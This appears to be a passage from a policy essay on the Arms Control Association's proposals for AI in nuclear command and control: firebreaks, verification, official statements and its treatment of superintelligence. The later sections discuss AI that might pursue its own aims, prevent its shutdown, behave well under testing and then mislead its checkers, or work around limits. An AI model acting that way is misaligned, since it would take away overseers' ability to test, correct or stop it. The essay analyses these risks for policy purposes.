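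Kimball's last major demand concerns nuclear policy more than AI. He wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This would help against any false alarm, whether or not AI was involved. It would also be among the hardest of his proposals to get adopted, because governments would have to change how they plan to use their weapons.

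The association is still working out the technical details through its Firebreaks project, which Liang coordinates and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page promises a "comprehensive menu of specific options" from the association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. The European Leadership Network's fuller description, also titled *Firebreaks*, calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations will first draw up possible safeguards. The partners will then test these for the United States with methods such as tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the proposals would work in those countries.

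The association's journal returned to the subject in November 2026 with Shanahan's September remarks and a feature by Darryl Scarborough. The association summarises Scarborough's argument as a call for security agreements that turn human control from a political principle into "operational safeguards".

### What have governments accepted?

The main official statements differ in how much of the nuclear decision they cover. The wording below comes from the notes to Kimball's speech.

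| Statement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | AI in warning, analysis and drafting options |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of command systems that contain AI, and no AI that starts a decision on nuclear use by itself | How much a system may recommend or filter |
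| Russian report to the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) review, May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Which tasks people must perform |
| US report to the same review | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Whether that person has any information that AI has not processed |

The American wording is the most useful to the association because "informing" covers the stage at which AI could mislead a leader. The General Assembly came closest to meeting the association's demand for detail by urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that implement human control, but its resolutions are not binding on them. None of the four statements requires a firebreak or rules out AI in target selection.

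Diplomats have sometimes removed commitments to keep humans in the loop. Klare and Liang wrote in 2024 that a US-led declaration on military AI recommended this for nuclear decisions. Shanahan later noted that the recommendation appeared only in a draft and that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The 2026 NPT review ended without an agreed outcome.

It is therefore hard to tell what the promises mean in practice. SIPRI (2026) found official information so unclear that it used reports of specific AI functions to judge where China, Russia and the United States might be applying human control. Scharre and Depp still call the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step. In September, Shanahan hoped that Donald Trump and Xi would begin turning the statement into concrete measures at a forthcoming meeting.

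Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, suggests in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues. In November the institute was starting a project to identify measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

### Would firebreaks work?

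A physical firebreak leaves no data link between the warning computers and the launch system, so a software fault cannot pass from one to the other without a person. A software firebreak is a check inside a connected system that blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. It may be easier to add, but it depends on code that a faulty update or an intruder could change.

A government can test its own firebreak by feeding false warnings into the system during an exercise. Proving to a rival that the firebreak works would be much harder, because inspectors would need access to some of the country's most secret networks, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's weapons.

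Klare cites Acton's argument that a pledge not to hack another state's nuclear command systems would be enforceable because the victim could detect an intrusion and retaliate. The same approach would not work for firebreaks, since a rival has no comparable way to detect that one is missing.

Verification matters less here than for limits on missiles, however, because a government that installs a firebreak reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch whatever its rivals do. Without verification, it mainly loses the chance to reassure them. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilising, so reassurance still matters. The regular reports that Kimball proposes might ease this fear a little, but other governments would have to take them largely on trust.

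Firebreaks are much weaker when AI has already shaped what the human reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system raises a false alarm in one crisis out of 100. An officer with independent information might fail to recognise one false alarm in ten, so an error would get through in one crisis out of 1,000. With the same firebreak, an officer who sees only the system's own summary might miss nine in ten, so an error would get through in nine crises out of 1,000.

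The association's proposal to separate warning from launch needs a further rule that the person deciding between the two must have some evidence unfiltered by the AI. Shanahan's disclosure requirement would help, because leaders would at least know which reports to question. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. These reviews could look for seemingly separate reports that depend on the same model.

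More time would also help, since people could check a warning against other sources. Of Kimball's proposals, ending prompt retaliation would therefore do the most to protect against false information. But better AI tracking of submarines and mobile launchers would make governments less willing to wait.

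## Does the association engage superintelligence or loss of control?

The Arms Control Association has begun to mention that people could lose control of advanced AI, but it has not developed the idea. In its 2023 report, Klare used "loss of human control" to mean that automation would weaken people's command over weapons and war. In August and September 2026, Kimball quoted a warning from AI company staff that their systems might advance beyond human understanding and control. He did not explain how this could happen, and his proposals all concern nuclear weapons or the military use of AI.

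### Two ways to lose control

In an operational loss of control, people lose effective command of weapons or of a conflict because automated systems are too fast, opaque or error-prone. The software has no aims of its own and may be quite crude. In a loss of control to AI, a system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct or stop it. People who worry about this often have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might foresee and prevent an attempt to shut it down.

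The difference matters because testing, slower procedures and human checks can catch accidental errors but are weaker against a system with its own aims. Such a system might behave well during tests and then mislead the person checking it.

### Skynet in the 2023 report

Klare is concerned with operational loss of control, which he attributes partly to military competition. Armed forces start by keeping people in charge, then reduce their role as the machines improve and rivals build their own. The US Navy's first large uncrewed ships will have room for a few people to handle tasks such as refuelling, but the Pentagon's research agency is designing one with no crew space. In 2018, Congressional Research Service analysts thought the US military might feel compelled to build fully autonomous ground weapons if an enemy's weapons made human control impractical. Commanders can also give up control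 in advance, for example by letting drones fire without human approval if they lose radio contact.

In all these cases people decide how much to delegate, and the danger is that the machine will do the job badly. Klare comes a little closer to the other meaning when he quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt warned that even the states using an AI weapon may not know how powerful it is or what it will do, though a weapon can be unpredictable in this way without having aims of its own.

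The only superintelligence in the report is Skynet, the computer in the 1984 film *The Terminator* that controls American nuclear weapons and starts a war to eliminate humanity. Klare titled his chapter on automated command "'Skynet' Revisited", and he describes Skynet as "superintelligent". That word appears nowhere else in the main text, and "existential" and "extinction" do not appear there. Klare does write of "Armageddon" and "humanity's fate", but in connection with nuclear war.

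Klare says that none of the Pentagon's plans for automating nuclear command resembles Skynet, but that they include "essential building blocks" for a system that would steadily reduce the role of people. He focuses on how much authority the machine has, whatever its motives. Another of his examples, the Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, has no motives. It is set to explode if the United States attacks, and it works as its builders intended.

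The chapter's most extreme scenario is a "flash war", an idea Klare takes from Paul Scharre. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost about a tenth of its value within minutes. In a flash war, one country's software misreads an opponent's movements as preparation for an attack, and other computers on the same side order preparations for retaliation. The opponent's software detects these and orders preparations of its own, which seem to confirm the first system's misreading. The exchange ends in a nuclear war that neither government wanted, although each system was doing the job its owners gave it.

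The analogy is weakest at the decision to launch. Stock exchanges already let algorithms trade without human approval in 2010, whereas Klare expects people to keep the final authority to launch. If they do, a flash war would stop short of a launch and leave two frightened governments with their forces on alert. That would still be very dangerous, but leaders would have a chance to stop the escalation, which traders did not have in 2010.

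### Extinction in Klare's magazine articles

Klare went further in two articles that *The Nation* ran in 2023, outside his work for the association. *The Future of AI Is War*, which first appeared on the website TomDispatch, opens with the possibility that "superintelligent machines" could fight one another and destroy all human life. Klare calls these machines "robot generals" and says the Pentagon's command projects could become the building blocks of a "Skynet-like mega-network".

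Klare imagines American and Chinese forces clashing near Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The Pentagon's JADC2 network orders heavy bombardment of bases and command systems in China, and China strikes American facilities in return. JADC2 then makes a "lightning decision" to use tactical nuclear weapons. He also suggests that such a system might "hallucinate" an enemy attack, much as chatbots invent facts, and that Russian and Chinese systems would probably make similar mistakes.

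Klare is still describing operational loss of control when he writes near the end that machines "could choose to annihilate us", although the phrase sounds like a loss of control to AI. In his scenarios, people die because faulty software fights a nuclear war on behalf of its owners, and he says extinction could be the "collateral damage" of such a war. No machine in the article turns against its own government or resists being switched off.

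Klare's evidence doesn't fully support his scenario. He cites an Army test in August 2020 in which sensors in Arizona tracked simulated enemy forces, computers in Washington state processed the data, and artillery in Arizona received firing instructions. The process reportedly took 20 seconds. This test and the howitzer test the following month show that machines can speed up a conventional strike, but not that the Pentagon would let JADC2 order a nuclear one. Klare also doesn't explain why the war would kill everyone rather than a very large number of people.

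Klare (2023) described loss of control to AI directly in *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons*, published in December. He began with the struggle at OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back five days later. Klare wrote that Altman and many colleagues believed they were close to superintelligence, which he defined as programs able to match all of human cognition and to program themselves. Critics feared that these programs might eventually "choose to eliminate humans altogether". Klare also cited a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released that May. The statement, which Altman had signed, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

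Klare used this debate as a parallel to the one over autonomous weapons. In both, he wrote, one side believed developers could make advanced AI safe, and the other doubted they could without much stronger safeguards. Most of the article is about the weapons. The United States was promoting a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, while Austria and others wanted a binding treaty. A UN committee had voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a study of the problem. The Pentagon had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons. Klare uses "going rogue" to mean weapons making unauthorised attacks on civilians.

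He reports the case that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, without saying whether he finds it convincing. But his last sentence calls for a greater effort to slow AI development in both Silicon Valley and Washington. Unlike the association's remedies, this would apply to the companies building the most advanced systems, but he gives no details.

### Shanahan on agents that are hard to control

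The fullest treatment in the association's journal is by a guest writer, Shanahan, who warned in 2025 about "emergent behaviour", which he defined as novel and unpredictable results that arise when relatively simple components interact. Nobody programs these results, so engineers may not know to test for them. A nuclear command network might behave in a way that no one expected even if each of its AI models works well alone. Shanahan cited Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who warned in 2018 that national security institutions could lose control of what they created.

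Shanahan was also worried about AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions across different systems with little or no supervision. He expected armed forces and intelligence services to adopt them after businesses did. Because agents can take the initiative and learn over time, their behaviour could become "difficult to predict or control". Shanahan added that it would be much harder to enforce limits on an advanced agent's actions than to direct it towards a task. An agent told to keep a communications link open, for instance, might do so in a way its operators would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

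An endnote by Shanahan comes closest to addressing loss of control to AI. It raises "misalignment", in which an AI pursues objectives that differ from what people intended. He describes language models and agents working together towards goals "beyond or contrary to human-defined boundaries", and cites June 2025 research on the subject by Miles Wang and colleagues. This danger differs from a warning system misreading a radar signal, because the agents would be competent and the problem would be their goals.

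Shanahan limits the point to nuclear operations, calling it "highly problematic" but not developing it further. He recommends strict limits set by people, detailed studies, tests in which experts try to make the systems fail, and a way for people to step in quickly when a system misbehaves. That last safeguard would be the hardest to rely on if agents were working around their limits, because people would first have to notice.

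### The warnings of July 2026

Three documents in July 2026 brought the association closer to the wider debate. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), a feature published in its journal on 7 July, treats AI companies as participants in arms control. According to the journal's summary, the organisers of a new initiative want governments, AI firms, security experts and people "concerned with human survival" to shape the technology together before current choices limit future ones. This is broader than the usual focus on armed forces, although the summary does not specify the threat to survival.

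A week later Kimball and two of the association's board members attended a Vatican assembly of Nobel laureates, AI company experts, faith leaders and nuclear specialists, which produced the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. Kimball quotes one line, which calls on governments, "frontier AI developers" (those building the most advanced AI), researchers and the international community to act now. In his September editorial he explains that the purpose is to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The appeal is addressed partly to AI companies, but Kimball presents it as a request for help with a nuclear problem.

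The third document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a statement about AI development itself by employees of the leading AI companies. Sina's *超千名AI从业者联名请求* (2026) dates its release to 28 July and reports 1,134 signatories that day. The number later rose to 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

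The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems improve AI, their abilities might grow faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Society might then need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Euronews' headline, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026), slightly overstates this request, because the statement asks for the means to slow down and does not call for an immediate slowdown.

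The statement doesn't say that AI would acquire its own aims, and a system could escape human control simply by being too complex to understand. Some signatories were more specific in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that AI development would outpace efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment. His colleague Leo Gao compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

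Within weeks, Kimball cited the warning in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), an August letter to supporters. He called the statement important and quoted its central passage about losing the ability to understand or control AI. He said the pace of development "may soon send us into new and unknown territory". He then returned to arguing that military regulation was failing to keep up and that nuclear-armed states needed to hold talks.

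In September Kimball quoted the statement again and added stronger language. He called "disarming AI" and preventing nuclear war "two existential challenges" that governments could no longer understand or manage separately. He also wrote that "recursive, self-improving, and agentic" systems would probably arrive soon and would increase the risk of catastrophe. "Recursive" refers to AI that helps build its own successors. This is the clearest sign that the association's leadership takes the subject seriously, since Kimball was writing in his own words as its director.

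### How much of an argument is there?

The association explains in detail why people might fail to keep operational control, but it offers only fragments of an explanation for loss of control to AI. Shanahan explains why agents may be hard to constrain, and Kimball repeats the companies' point that progress could outpace understanding. Neither explains why a system would develop harmful aims or why people could not switch it off. Kimball also doesn't say how self-improving AI would raise the nuclear danger. It might get into command networks, help an attacker locate submarines, or frighten a government that was losing the race to build it, and each of these would need a different response.

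None of these texts estimates how likely humans are to lose control to AI. This is a smaller weakness, because the association also gives no probability for a nuclear war caused by AI, and nobody has good data for estimating one. But Kimball calls both challenges existential without making clear whether he thinks they are equally urgent, or whether he thinks AI would threaten human survival if there were no nuclear weapons.

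The gap is widest on policy. In his editorial, Kimball asks for much the same nuclear safeguards as in his July speech, along with independent audits of the use of AI tools in nuclear operations. The audits would not cover the laboratories where companies train new models. Both of his texts also omit the signatories' main request, for tools to set the pace of AI development. He uses their account of the danger to add urgency to proposals he already supported. A short editorial and a letter that ends with an appeal for donations are not the places for a full theory of AI risk, but the association has not published one elsewhere under its own name.

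### A sensible limit or a missing danger?

There is a good case for the narrow focus. The association knows how nuclear forces work and how governments negotiate over them, and few AI safety groups do. Its proposals are useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. A firebreak between warning and launch systems would stop an unauthorised order caused by a software fault, a hacker or a misaligned agent, so its designers don't need to settle which is most likely. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes a compatible view, treating military AI as a problem that deserves its own specialists and asking AI researchers to join them.

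The tools of nuclear arms control may also work poorly for advanced AI. Inspectors can count missiles, and it is hard to hide a submarine yard. Klare points out that software is hard to count in this way, and that states cannot agree on which cyberweapons are offensive. AI is also mostly a commercial product with many peaceful uses. An organisation that applied its nuclear methods to AI in general could give confident advice on a subject it did not understand.

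The main objection is that AI could cause a catastrophe without involving nuclear command. A system that escaped human control might attack power grids or help to create a dangerous virus, and no firebreak in a missile network would prevent this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat loss of control as a separate danger, alongside terrorism and a rival state's attempt to dominate through AI. They think loss of control could follow from the automation of AI research, which also worried the July signatories.

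Their paper also describes a danger within the association's own field. If one state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals might sabotage the project for fear of permanent domination, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would deter such a race, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. But an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable technology could start the kind of escalation that Klare fears, even if AI had no role in nuclear command. The association does not consider this possibility in any of the texts discussed here.

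The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, shows that a nuclear policy group can take a wider view. It has a joint project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme dangers from AI. The project covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as nuclear weapons and military autonomy. The partnership let the federation widen its scope without supplying all the expertise itself.

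The division of labour is therefore a defensible way to choose projects, but it is harder to reconcile with Kimball's own claim that the two dangers can no longer be governed in isolation. If he is right, the association needs at least to ask whether its nuclear safeguards would hold against AI that behaves differently when people are testing it. It could also help with the request Kimball left out. Any agreement to pace AI development would require rival governments to check on one another without revealing their secrets, and the association has worked on that problem for more than fifty years.
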